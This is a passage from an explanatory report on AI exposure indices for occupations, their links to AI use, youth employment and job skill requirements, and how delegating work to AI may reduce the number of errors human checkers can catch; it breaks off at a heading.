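When fitting its weights, the MIT team counted a zero in the record of AI use for less if its own models had rated the task as one AI could do. If the seven models gave a task an average score of 0.8, its zero counted a fifth as much as a positive value. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable zeros, but it is circular, as the team acknowledges, because the record is supposed to correct the models' scores and those same scores determine how much its zeros count.

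Recorded AI use on a task also doesn't necessarily mean that people have delegated its main work. The fitted index puts 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use in the lowest class. Most of these involve some drafting or documentation but consist mainly of other work. An inspector might have Claude write up the notes and still do the whole inspection by hand. The task would count as having recorded AI use, but the inspector would have lost no practice at inspecting.

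### What workers report

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they can cover every AI product. Henseke and colleagues compared their index with what 5,762 British workers, surveyed between late 2023 and mid-2024, said about the technology they used at work. They compared workers only with others in the same broad class of occupation. The effects below are for a move up half the exposure ranking, roughly from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

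| Technology the worker reports using | Change in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Automated machinery | −3.7 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Software that supports decisions | +17.8 |
| Tools for sharing information | +23.9 |
| AI software | +22.6 |
| AI software, among workers with similar use of the other three | +14.9 |

The result for machinery shows that the index doesn't simply pick out jobs with a lot of technology. But about a third of the link between the index and AI use disappears once the comparison accounts for the other tools, so the index partly measures how digital a job is. Its effect on AI use is still 15.4 points with nine other exposure measures in the calculation, so it adds information that they don't capture.

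The gap in use between exposed and unexposed jobs was also growing. Among the most exposed fifth of workers, predicted AI use rose from 31 percent in the last quarter of 2023 to 47 percent in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth, it stayed below 10 percent. This is good evidence that exposure predicts adoption, at least in the early years.

The match is weaker evidence about delegation, because the survey asked whether people used AI software, and a worker who checks spelling with it gives the same answer as one who hands over whole reports. Henseke and colleagues add that the same public story about AI may have influenced both workers and models. A worker who has heard that AI solves problems may be more likely to call problem-solving software "AI", which would inflate the match.

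Henseke and colleagues therefore also compared their ratings with 630 topics of Claude conversations, which they matched to the 44 activities without the 2023 filter. Within an occupation group, activities that ranked higher in exposure by half the list ranked higher in Claude traffic by roughly a quarter of the list. The link held with each of the nine raters. It was weaker, but still clear, when they matched topics to activities by similar wording instead of having a language model match them.

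### How ratings age

Many studies still use the 2023 labels, including employment analyses from 2026. The MIT team says this is because nobody designed the original measurement to be repeated. Lund and colleagues trace the scores through research by universities, companies and governments. Some of that research covers Denmark and the United Kingdom, where researchers first had to match American occupations to local ones.

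AI has changed a lot in the meantime. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, so it grew eightfold in a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still growing exponentially. METR focuses on abilities that matter for AI research, such as coding, so we can't assume its results hold for nursing or law, but they apply quite directly to the engineer on call.

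AI progress has been more uneven on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So it would be a mistake to update every old label by the same amount.

The Eloundou scale also has no label that ranks above E1. If AI could halve the time an engineer needed to write a fix in 2023 and can now write the whole fix unattended, the task gets an E1 both times. This may be tolerable for employment research, but it hides a change that matters for oversight, from a tool that speeds up the engineer's practice to one that can replace it.

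Re-rating the tasks with a newer model doesn't solve the problem. The nine models that Henseke and colleagues used came out between 2024 and 2026, when AI's abilities were growing fast, yet the newer models did not generally give higher ratings. Average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across Google's models, while across OpenAI's it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. A new rating reflects both changes in AI and changes in how the model doing the rating judges tasks. To separate the two, researchers could give old and new models the same written description of what AI can do, then change the description while keeping the models the same.

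## Whether exposure predicts changes in employment and required skills

Exposure scores predict, at least roughly, where people use AI. Economists usually care more about what happens to the workers, so they have tested the scores mostly against employment and, more recently, against the skills that jobs require. Neither outcome measures missed errors, but employment affects how many people are available to check work, which is one part of oversight capacity. The skills a job requires are easy to confuse with skill at checking work.

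In a famous early forecast, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. They extended experts' judgements on 70 occupations to about 700. In September 2025, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote that the widespread effects on employment that people feared in the 2010s had not materialized. Frey and Osborne had estimated what would be technically possible rather than how many jobs would be lost, so this doesn't strictly refute them, but it does show that an exposure score can be far from an employment forecast.

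Later indices have not done well on their own either. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Frank and others in which no single index predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five, including Frey and Osborne's and the Eloundou scores, accounted for about 30 percent of the variation between occupations. Education, skills and region already accounted for 57.5 percent, and adding the combination raised this to 75.5 percent. The gain is useful, but the weights favour the most informative scores and would need testing on later data before anyone could call the result a forecast.

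### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that exposure predicts employment concerns people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou score, with *d* at 0.5, and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

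Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent from its 2022 level in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The 16 percent figure that many people still quote comes from an earlier version of the paper, with data up to September 2025. It adjusts for shocks that hit individual firms, so it isn't comparable with the unadjusted figures, in which the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

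Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth and 6 percent in the whole sample, so there was no mass job loss. Employers mostly didn't dismiss young workers in exposed jobs, but they hired fewer new ones. Fewer young workers left or lost these jobs than before.

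Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate automated from collaborative use of Claude. They compared occupations on automated, collaborative and total use together. An increase of one standard deviation in automated use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25, and the association weakened with age. Collaborative use was not associated with slower growth, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth.

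Junior employment seems to have fallen more in occupations where people delegate tasks to AI than in those where AI is merely useful. An index that doesn't distinguish the two will flag some occupations where young workers are doing fine.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger used the résumés of about 65 million American workers and found a similar fall inside firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business. According to Gan, who cites the May 2026 version, a year and a half after early 2023 these firms' junior employment had dropped about 9 percent compared with other firms. Here too, the firms were hiring fewer juniors rather than losing more of them, and senior employment showed no break in trend.

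Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison uses the recruitment of AI specialists as a sign of actual adoption, which helps in judging whether AI is the cause. It is weaker evidence about exposure scores because it doesn't depend on them. Firms that recruit AI specialists may also differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring, such as a plan to reorganize regardless of AI. The pattern also isn't universal, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects of less than 1 percent in Denmark.

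### Remote work and other explanations

Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and working from home, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom for both. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) calculated a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure across 683 occupations. Remote work and generative AI spread within a few years of each other, so anyone who compares exposed with unexposed jobs can easily mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

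Remote work could reduce junior hiring even without AI. Junior employees take up some of their senior colleagues' time, and firms accept this partly because juniors will one day be seniors. If juniors are harder to supervise remotely, or learn more slowly, hiring them becomes a worse investment. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3 percent more feedback and wrote better code, with the largest gains among younger and newer staff.

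Lambert and Schindler compared the two explanations using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. On its own, AI exposure predicts a fall in juniors' share of new hires. By 2025, that share had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations with exposure two standard deviations higher. Remote-work exposure on its own predicts a similar fall. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work barely changes, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Even adding a single yes-or-no marker for remote-work exposure made the AI effect statistically insignificant.

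Lambert and Schindler also found that, among firms with similar exposure to remote work and AI, those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. They couldn't run the equivalent test for AI because they had no measure of actual AI adoption with similar coverage. They don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, since their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

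Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure to their own comparison. The table shows how much less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
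| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (indistinguishable from zero) |

Remote work explains little of the gap here, and it is not clear why the two teams disagree. But they measure different things. If a firm halves its hiring at every level, juniors' share of new hires stays the same but the number of young workers falls. The payroll data also extend later and cover only one country.

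Interest rates were another possible explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring, because they rose steeply in 2022 and might have hit exposed industries hardest. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued that rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately, which is consistent with the results in the table.

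Education is a more serious problem, since controlling for it removes about half of the gap. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, and the market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be particularly good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the 9.1 figure is too low. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among jobs that don't require a degree.

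The paper also notes that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. It adds that the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and that the gap is larger in this sample than in national surveys. It describes its results as descriptive facts rather than estimates of what AI caused.

Even if remote work caused the fall in junior hiring, exposure scores could still give a useful early warning, because many of the occupations exposed to AI can also be done remotely. But the scores would be wrong about exposed jobs that people do on site, and relying on them would lead to the wrong remedy. Reserving routine work for humans won't bring back juniors if employers stopped hiring them because supervising them over video was too hard. Whatever the cause, hiring fewer juniors now could leave fewer experienced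 people to check work later.

### A trend older than ChatGPT

Gan followed 323 groups of white-collar occupations from 2012 to 2025. The more exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before 2022, too early for generative AI to be the cause. Gan estimates that occupations with an Eloundou exposure score 0.2 higher than others grew more slowly by about 1.1 percentage points a year in 2016–19, 0.7 in 2019–22 and 1.8 in 2022–25.

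The last gap is clearly larger than the one during the pandemic, but Gan could not distinguish it from the one before the pandemic. A researcher whose data start in 2019 will therefore see a break after ChatGPT, while one whose data start in 2016 will see an old trend that may have sped up. Even a clear break would show only when the change happened, not what caused it, since many other things happened after 2022.

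The results also depend on which occupations are compared. Between 2019 and 2025, white-collar occupations with a higher score on Gan's own measure of AI capability grew more slowly. When Gan compared occupations only within the same family, such as office support, education or computing, the association was no longer statistically significant. Most of it came from differences between families, which also differ in schooling, regulation, offshoring and long-run demand. This makes exposure less useful as a warning, because regulators already know that office clerks and nurses face different prospects and need a score that can distinguish between jobs in the same family, such as computing.

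Recorded use did better on this test. From 2022 to 2025, employment grew about 2.4 percent less in an occupation with one standard deviation more Claude use than others in its family. But the recorded conversations begin in December 2024, two years into the period. Although they can describe where employment was falling, nobody could have used them to predict the fall. Causation may also run the other way, if people turn to Claude because their team has shrunk.

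Gan also scored how much each occupation's tasks involve producing work rather than judging it. Production-heavy occupations grew more slowly in every period since 2012, again mostly because of differences between occupational families, and Gan found no change in this pattern after 2022. When Gan split white-collar occupations by both this score and Claude use, only the group high on both lost jobs on average, about 4.6 percent from 2022 to 2025. The other three groups grew by 3.4 to 6.9 percent. Part of that difference remains when comparing occupations within the same family. But Gan could not show that the combination does more harm than the two characteristics would separately.

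From 2019 to 2025, average pay rose faster in production-heavy occupations, even though falling demand for their work should have held it down. One possible explanation is that the lowest-paid workers left first, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay increased.

Comparing the same occupation across industries avoids the family problem, because an accountant in banking and an accountant in construction belong to the same family. Gan found that production-heavy occupations grew more slowly in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. In 2022–25, the difference was about 0.5 percent a year for an occupation one standard deviation more production-heavy in a sector one standard deviation higher in AI use. The estimate for 2016–19 was similar, at about 0.6 percent, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That similarity makes generative AI a doubtful explanation. Sectors with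 more AI also use more specialized software, and when Gan controlled for software, the AI effect changed sign. A finer comparison across 198 industries showed no effect.

### A null result for young workers

Gan also tested whether young people in exposed white-collar occupations became less likely to have a job after 2022. Gan used 185,061 yearly records from 2019 to 2025 from the Current Population Survey, the US government's main household survey of work. Comparing people aged 22 to 30 with people aged 35 to 64, Gan found no difference linked to exposure. The test could have detected a change of about 0.8 percentage points, in a group where 97.6 percent had jobs.

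This result need not contradict the payroll results, because the survey test includes only people who are working or looking for work, and it assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Suppose employers would normally hire 1,000 new programmers but this year hire 810, and the other 190 graduates take jobs in shops or go back to university. Those 190 have never worked as programmers, so they don't count as unemployed programmers, and the employment rate among young programmers doesn't change.

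The null result is therefore good evidence against a wave of layoffs that left many young white-collar workers unemployed. It can't rule out a fall in hiring, which is what Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Gan's younger group also includes people up to age 30, while the gap in the payroll data is much smaller for workers aged 26 and over.

Lund and colleagues report that Dominski and Lee found effects in the same survey. Dominski and Lee built an index with five stages of AI capability and compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. An extra 10 points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of between 5.6 and 8.5 percentage points, and with slightly shorter working hours. This result differs from Gan's even though both come from the same survey, which shows how much depends on the choice of index, outcome and comparison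 group.

### What jobs require

A few researchers have looked at skill instead of employment. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, used the part of O\*NET that rates about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge for each occupation. Each of these capabilities has a level, meaning how much of it the job demands, and an importance, meaning how much it matters in the job. They multiplied the two:

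required proficiency = level × importance

The outcome they wanted to explain is the change in this number between 2011 and 2025.

One measure of exposure to AI uses 383 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models in areas such as mathematics and coding. A language model matched each test to the capabilities with the most similar descriptions, and a capability counts as more exposed if AI scores well on its tests. Deductive reasoning was the most exposed capability by this measure. The other measure counts publications about AI that seem to concern each capability.

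The results differ in direction depending on the comparison. The last column shows the change associated with 0.25 more exposure on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Comparison | Exposure measure | Coefficient | Change in required proficiency, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities within an occupation | Benchmarks | +0.020 | +0.5 |
| Capabilities within an occupation | Publications | +0.017 | +0.4 |
| Whole occupations | Benchmarks | −0.140 | −3.5 |
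| Whole occupations | Publications | −0.260 | −6.5 |

Requirements for more exposed capabilities can hold up better within each job even when more exposed jobs lose more on average. For example, an accountant's required reasoning might fall by 2 points and required manual skill by 6, while a carpenter's required reasoning rises by 1 and required manual skill falls by 1. Reasoning, the more exposed capability, would do better than manual skill in both jobs. But accounting, the more exposed job, would lose 4 points on average, while carpentry's average would not change.

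Cantarella and colleagues conclude that AI is associated with narrower, more specialized jobs, which demand more of a few capabilities and less overall. The claim that jobs demand more of a few capabilities needs care, because a positive coefficient within occupations means only that exposed capabilities did better than unexposed ones in the same job. As the example shows, that can happen while both decline, and they report that declines predominated in all four broad occupational groups they looked at. "Narrower" is also an interpretation, because the occupation-level number combines all the capabilities, so a small drop in everything looks the same as the loss of a few.

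Timing is a bigger problem, because the benchmark scores cover 2023 to 2025 but the change in required proficiency is measured from 2011. Most of that period had passed before ChatGPT existed. O\*NET doesn't update every occupation each year, so where a 2025 rating was missing, Cantarella and colleagues used the latest one available, which could date from as early as 2013. Some of the changes they link to language models must therefore have happened before those models came out.

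The publication counts do cover the whole period, but they rank stamina as the capability most exposed to AI. Cantarella and colleagues suggest that this reflects interest in robots. The search terms may be part of the reason, because they include "sustained performance", a phrase that could easily appear in a paper about software.

The finding within occupations also depends on the importance ratings, which enter both the exposure measure and the outcome. When Cantarella and colleagues left importance out of the outcome, the benchmark coefficient fell from 0.020 to 0.008 and was only marginally significant. The publication coefficient fell to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

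The breakdown by type of capability is perhaps the most informative result for oversight, because skills and knowledge are what people are most likely to lose through lack of practice. The decline across occupations is statistically clear only for abilities, which O\*NET defines as enduring attributes and which include strength and eyesight. The coefficients for skills and for knowledge are also negative but could be due to chance. Within occupations, more exposure went with rising requirements for all but a few capabilities. Critical thinking and judgement were among the exceptions, but mainly on the publication measure.

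Gan cites two studies of the Chinese recruitment site Zhaopin that suggest requirements are higher in exposed occupations. In one, greater exposure went with higher demands for education and experience. In the other, advertisements for exposed occupations listed more skills, and more complex ones, after ChatGPT's release, while applicants got fewer positive replies. Employers can ask for more when they have many applicants for few positions, so longer lists of requirements don't prove that the work has become harder.

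In its fourth *Economic Index* report, from January 2026, Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling each task needs, removed the tasks that Claude already covers, and compared the average for the remaining tasks with the average for the whole job. The remaining tasks needed less schooling on average, because people use Claude disproportionately for the more demanding ones. Travel agents, for instance, would no longer plan complicated trips but would still sell tickets. In some jobs, such as property management, the remaining tasks needed more schooling, because Claude would take over bookkeeping and leave negotiation.

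To apply the calculation to the invented on-call engineer, suppose writing fixes requires 16 years of schooling, tracing faults 17, replacing hardware 12 and checking fixes against records 14. Weighted by the earlier time shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, her job averages 15.3 years. If Claude covers the first two tasks, the remaining two average about 12.7 years, so the job looks much less skilled.

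The calculation assumes that she is no longer involved in the tasks Claude covers and takes on no new ones. But if she still has to approve Claude's fixes, she needs to understand the work that the calculation removed. Schooling is also a poor measure of practice, since she needed the same degree whether she last traced a fault yesterday or three years ago.

### Why requirements don't reveal ability

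All of these measures describe jobs, and a job's requirements can change differently from the skill of the person who does it. When a company gives its repairs to an AI agent, the engineer's job immediately requires less debugging, but her skill has hardly changed. Later, when only the hard faults reach her, an O\*NET survey might show that her job requires more debugging skill than before, even though she is getting less practice.

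Similarly, employment figures could show that a team still has ten engineers, but not whether they can find a fault without the agent or now approve five times as many fixes. A fall in junior hiring can even make a workforce look more skilled. Suppose a team has five seniors who each catch 80 percent of planted errors and five juniors who each catch 40 percent, for an average of 60 percent. If the juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to 80 percent, although no one has improved and the team has half as many checkers. If the seniors then slip to 70 percent through lack of practice, the average is still higher than at the start. Only testing the same people without the agent, before and after they delegate the work, would reveal that loss.

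## Separating producing work from judging it

Required skills, employment figures and a single capability score can't show who checks the work. Suppose AI could do half of an on-call engineer's job. If it only writes the fixes, she still reviews them but gets less practice writing code. If it only reviews them, she still writes code but no longer decides what reaches customers. If it does both, no person reviews the fixes. Her job could get the same exposure score in all three cases.

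People already use AI for judging as well as drafting. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot. Writing was the most common use, but people also used it to evaluate and diagnose programs and systems. Advising on and evaluating products, services and technologies was among the activities that fell most heavily on the assistant's side of the conversation. Some of those users may have wanted only a second opinion before deciding for themselves.

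The finished output doesn't show the human's role either. In the June edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) compared blog posts that people produced with different Claude products. The median conversation in the chat products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in the coding agent Claude Code had a single human prompt. A person probably judges several drafts over 13 rounds, but has at most the final result to judge after a single prompt.

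*Working with AI* (2025), an analysis of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, classified the user's goal separately from the AI's action. In 40 percent of conversations, the two had no work activity in common. For example, an engineer's goal might be to repair a service, while the AI explains an error message. Separate labels are more informative than a single one, but they don't distinguish producing a repair from deciding whether the repair is any good.

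### Two scores for every task

Gan separates execution, which means producing a first version of an output, from evaluation, which means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use. Gan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, give each of 19,265 O\*NET task statements an execution score from 0 to 100. Writing, calculating, building and operating score high, while inspecting, diagnosing, auditing and approving score low. If a statement mixes execution and evaluation, the score is based on the dominant mental act.

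In a separate run, the same model scored the same statements for AI capability. A task gets 100 if a current frontier model with typical tools could do all of it to a professional standard. This is stricter than the Eloundou rubric, which only requires AI to halve the time the task takes. Neither rubric accounts for whether using AI for the task would be legal or affordable.

These O\*NET tasks show how the scores combine:

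| Task | Execution | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Compute payment schedules | 95 | 95 |
| Review manuscripts for publication | 5 | 82 |
| Clean shelves, counters and tables | 100 | 2 |
| Inspect finished dies for defects | 5 | 6 |

A capability index gives fairly similar scores to calculating payment schedules and evaluating manuscripts, since AI could do most of either task. But an office that delegates the schedules loses practice at calculating, while a publisher that delegates the evaluations lets AI decide which books are good enough to print.

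Gan averages the task scores within each occupation, counting core tasks double, and scales the result from 0 to 1. The average execution score across 400 white-collar occupations is 0.62, so O\*NET describes even office work as more producing than judging. Gan's main scores use task descriptions from 2021, and scores built from the 2026 descriptions correlate with them at 0.996. The measure is stable, but O\*NET revises its descriptions slowly, so this stability is weak evidence that people's actual mix of producing and judging hasn't changed.

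### Surgery and proofreading

Economists often sort work by how routine it is, because computers are good at tasks with fixed rules. Gan's rubric explicitly separates this distinction from the one between producing and judging. A complex heart operation is far from routine, but it scores 90 for execution because the surgeon is carrying out a procedure. Checking a finished text for spelling and grammar scores only 10, since it is a form of judging, even though it is routine.

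The same contrast appears between occupations. Oral surgeons score 0.81 on execution, though their work is much less routine than average. Proofreaders do highly routine work but score 0.48, which is low for a white-collar job. Across white-collar occupations, the correlation between execution and routineness is 0.43, so routineness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in execution scores.

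An employer who delegates the routine tasks first may therefore hand over a lot of checking. Comparing every weld with a specification, for example, is dull, rule-bound work, but it may be the last chance to find a bad weld.

### How far people agree with the scores

Gan tested the execution score against human judgement. Four people scored 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the occupations, the model's scores or each other's answers. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores, and typically differed from that average by about 12 points.

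The four human coders disagreed widely with each other. Any two of them differed by an average of 24 points on the same task, and their scores correlated at only 0.52. One coder's scores averaged 55.5 across all the tasks, while another's averaged 74.3.

Disagreement over some of the statements is easy to understand. O\*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* lists correcting errors "by making appropriate changes and rechecking the program" as a task. One reader could call this producing because the programmer rewrites code, while another could call it half judging because the programmer also has to find the error and confirm that it is gone.

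Because the human average is unreliable, Gan calculates that even a perfect score would correlate with it at only about 0.89. Gan also left out each coder in turn and compared that person's scores, and the model's, with the average of the other three. The correlations were between 0.54 and 0.67 for the person left out and between 0.75 and 0.81 for the model. Each person has quirks, and the model may have matched the average more closely simply because training on a vast amount of human writing brings its answers close to the average opinion.

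Still, the audit is good evidence that the scores reflect an ordinary reading of the task descriptions rather than one model's unusual interpretation of execution. Two other companies' models, Doubao and Gemini, matched the human average about equally well. But the scores can't be checked against a correct answer, and a difference of 10 or 15 points between two tasks means little when people differ by 24 points.

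Occupation scores should be more reliable because each averages roughly two dozen tasks, so individual disagreements partly cancel out. The audit couldn't confirm this because only 16 of the 180 occupations in the sample contributed more than one task. The scoring also had a small flaw. Gan hid the job titles but gave the model tasks in O\*NET's order, 25 at a time, so neighbouring tasks often came from the same job. When Gan rescored 500 tasks in random order, individual scores moved by about 6 points, but the overall average barely changed.

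These results describe how tasks were classified and don't measure the workers who do them. The coders more or less agreed that approving a loan is judging, but their agreement isn't evidence that a particular loan officer can spot a bad loan.

### Programmers, underwriters and bank examiners

In white-collar occupations, the execution score has a correlation of about −0.35 with AI capability. Jobs with more judging therefore tend to be somewhat more exposed, contrary to the common picture of AI drafting and people deciding. Part of the reason may be that some white-collar producers, such as surgeons and floral designers, work with their hands. The relationship is weak and explains about 12 percent of the variation, and Gan found occupations with every combination of high and low scores. A list of the most exposed occupations will therefore include both jobs that are mostly producing and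 jobs that are mostly judging.

Computer programming is an example of an occupation where AI capability is high and much of the work is execution. Programmers write and revise programs, draw up workflow charts and document their work. They also do some checking, such as trial runs, and some review colleagues' work. If AI takes over the writing, programmers can in principle spend their time on review.

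Insurance underwriters have one of the lowest execution scores, 0.30, although Gan also rates AI as highly capable in their work. According to O\*NET OnLine's *Insurance Underwriters*, they examine an applicant's health, finances or property to judge the risk, estimate possible losses from a catastrophe, and authorize reinsurance, which is cover the insurer buys for itself. They produce little apart from letters and answers to agents' questions, so an AI that takes over most of this job makes the decisions.

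An underwriter could still approve each of those decisions, but checking one properly would mean examining the same documents again, which removes much of the time saved. She may also get slower feedback than a programmer, because bad code often fails as soon as it runs, while an underpriced policy can look sound until the claims arrive years later.

Financial examiners, who check that banks obey the law and stay solvent, are another judging-heavy occupation where AI is relatively capable. They review balance sheets, verify cash reserves and, according to O\*NET OnLine, review auditors' reports for weaknesses, so part of their job is to check the work of other checkers. If a bank's auditors and its examiner all relied on the same AI model, they might all miss an error that the model couldn't recognize.

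Even these jobs involve some producing. Examiners write reports and train other examiners, and new examiners may learn to recognize a troubled bank by drafting reports. An occupation's average also doesn't show who does which tasks. Beginners probably do more of the producing and senior staff more of the judging, but O\*NET has one task list for both.

### Losing the practice or handing over the verdict

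The split between producing and judging suggests that the danger differs by job. In programming, where AI is good at producing work, people may lose the practice that makes them good judges. Underwriters may hand over the judging itself, because AI is good at it, and they would lose their practice at the same time because judging is the work they do.

In Gan's theory of the labour market, some fixed share of judging always stays with people, because employers can't fully delegate certification, liability and responsibility. This assumption partly rules out the handover of judging to AI. It is plausible as a description of who signs, but an underwriter who signs 300 AI decisions a day keeps the liability without doing much of the judging.

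The two dangers can also reinforce each other, as Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show with a mathematical model of a worker who decides what to delegate and how hard to check it. The model treats skill at producing and skill at checking as separate abilities. If the worker delegates everything and redoes whatever errors she catches, the chance of success is

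*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *c* × *p*ᵥᵥ

Here *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of getting a task right, *p*ᵥᵥ is the worker's, and *c* is the share of the AI's errors she catches. In the main illustration, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. If she catches half of the AI's errors, the two together succeed about 78 percent of the time, more than she does alone. If she catches fewer than about 38 percent, she would get more tasks right by doing them all without the AI.

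A worker may delegate anyway, because she saves the effort while her employer bears much of the cost of the errors. She also gains less from checking if she is bad at it. In the model, small differences in checking skill can therefore separate workers who review carefully from workers who don't review at all, even if none of them are lazy or too trusting. The formula favors checking, since it assumes that nobody ever rejects correct work. It also treats skills as fixed, so the model shows what workers might do after their skills have faded, but not the fading itself.

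Nobody has tested either danger with Gan's score. Gan has compared the score with employment and pay but not with missed errors, and calls the idea that lost practice weakens judgement a research hypothesis. To test the handover, researchers would need records of who actually made each decision and which errors were missed.

### O\*NET's own ratings of judging

The main objection to the execution score is that O\*NET already measures something very similar. It rates whole occupations on broad activities. These activities, defined in O\*NET OnLine's *Browse by Work Activities*, include judging whether something complies with standards, assessing the quality of things or people, and inspecting equipment for defects. In the questionnaire behind the ratings, *Appendix G OE Work Activities Questionnaire Sept 2021* (2021), respondents rate each activity's importance and level. The example levels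 for assessing quality range from deciding whether to remove a damaged tree to valuing a newly discovered ancient artwork.

Gan combined several of these O\*NET ratings into one measure of evaluation work and found that it predicts employment better than the execution score. Its correlation with white-collar job growth from 2019 to 2025 is 0.41, compared with −0.22 for execution. Adding the execution score to this measure explains only another 0.6 percent of the variation in growth. The ratings also come from people rather than from a language model reading single sentences.

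Gan accepts all this but defends the new score on other grounds. O\*NET's ratings describe whole occupations, while the execution score applies to the same individual tasks as the capability score, so the two scores can be paired. Researchers could also apply the rubric to task lists without O\*NET ratings, such as those in job advertisements.

For oversight, this is a strong reply. O\*NET's measure includes coaching and giving advice, which may help it predict growth in management or teaching but have little to do with catching errors. And only paired scores can show which part of a job AI could take over. Take two invented jobs that each consist half of drafting and half of reviewing:

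| | AI capability at drafting | AI capability at reviewing | Average capability | AI-capable judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Job B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The last column multiplies each task's share of the job by how much of the task is judging and by AI's capability at it, then adds up the results. AI could take over nearly all the reviewing in job B but almost none of it in job A. Errors in the task scores would carry over into this column, so small differences between occupations wouldn't mean much, but a gap this wide would. The occupation averages that Gan used in the employment comparisons are identical for the two jobs, because both score 0.5 for execution and 0.5 for capability. O\*NET's ratings could easily be identical too.

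## How delegation reduces the errors people can catch

Paired scores can show which part of a job AI could take over, but not how many errors people would then miss. Delegation can cause people to miss more errors if AI produces more output than they have time to check, which can become a problem within weeks. People can also get worse at recognizing errors as they get less practice. This happens more slowly, and a good automated checker can hide the loss of skill for as long as the checker works.

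### More output for the same checkers

Gan treats checking as a question of capacity:

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*), up to a maximum of 1

Here *m* is the share of checking that software can do, *V* is the time people have for checking, *κ* is the human time each output needs, and *G* is the number of outputs. In the earlier example, where doubling the output cut the share from 0.6 to 0.4, *m* was 0.2. Suppose the staff had 50 hours to check 100 fixes that each need an hour. To get back to 0.6 with 200 fixes, they would need either 100 hours, or the same 50 hours and tests that do about 47 percent of the checking.

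The formula leaves out the number of errors in the output, but that is easy to add. Suppose a tenth of the fixes are faulty, and a check of either kind catches 80 percent of the faults it could find. With 100 fixes, 10 are faulty, checks cover 6 of those and catch 4.8, and 5.2 reach customers. With 200 fixes, 13.6 faulty ones reach customers. If the AI's fixes were faulty half as often, 6.8 would still reach customers, more than the 5.2 from 100 fixes. The fault rate would have to fall below about 3.8 percent for customers to receive fewer faulty fixes than before. These figures assume the team chooses which fixes to check at random, and it would do better by picking the riskiest.

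This argument depends on the volume of fixes rising. If AI writes the same 100 fixes in less time, the engineers could spend the hours they save on checking, and the share checked would go up.

### Peer review at a machine learning conference

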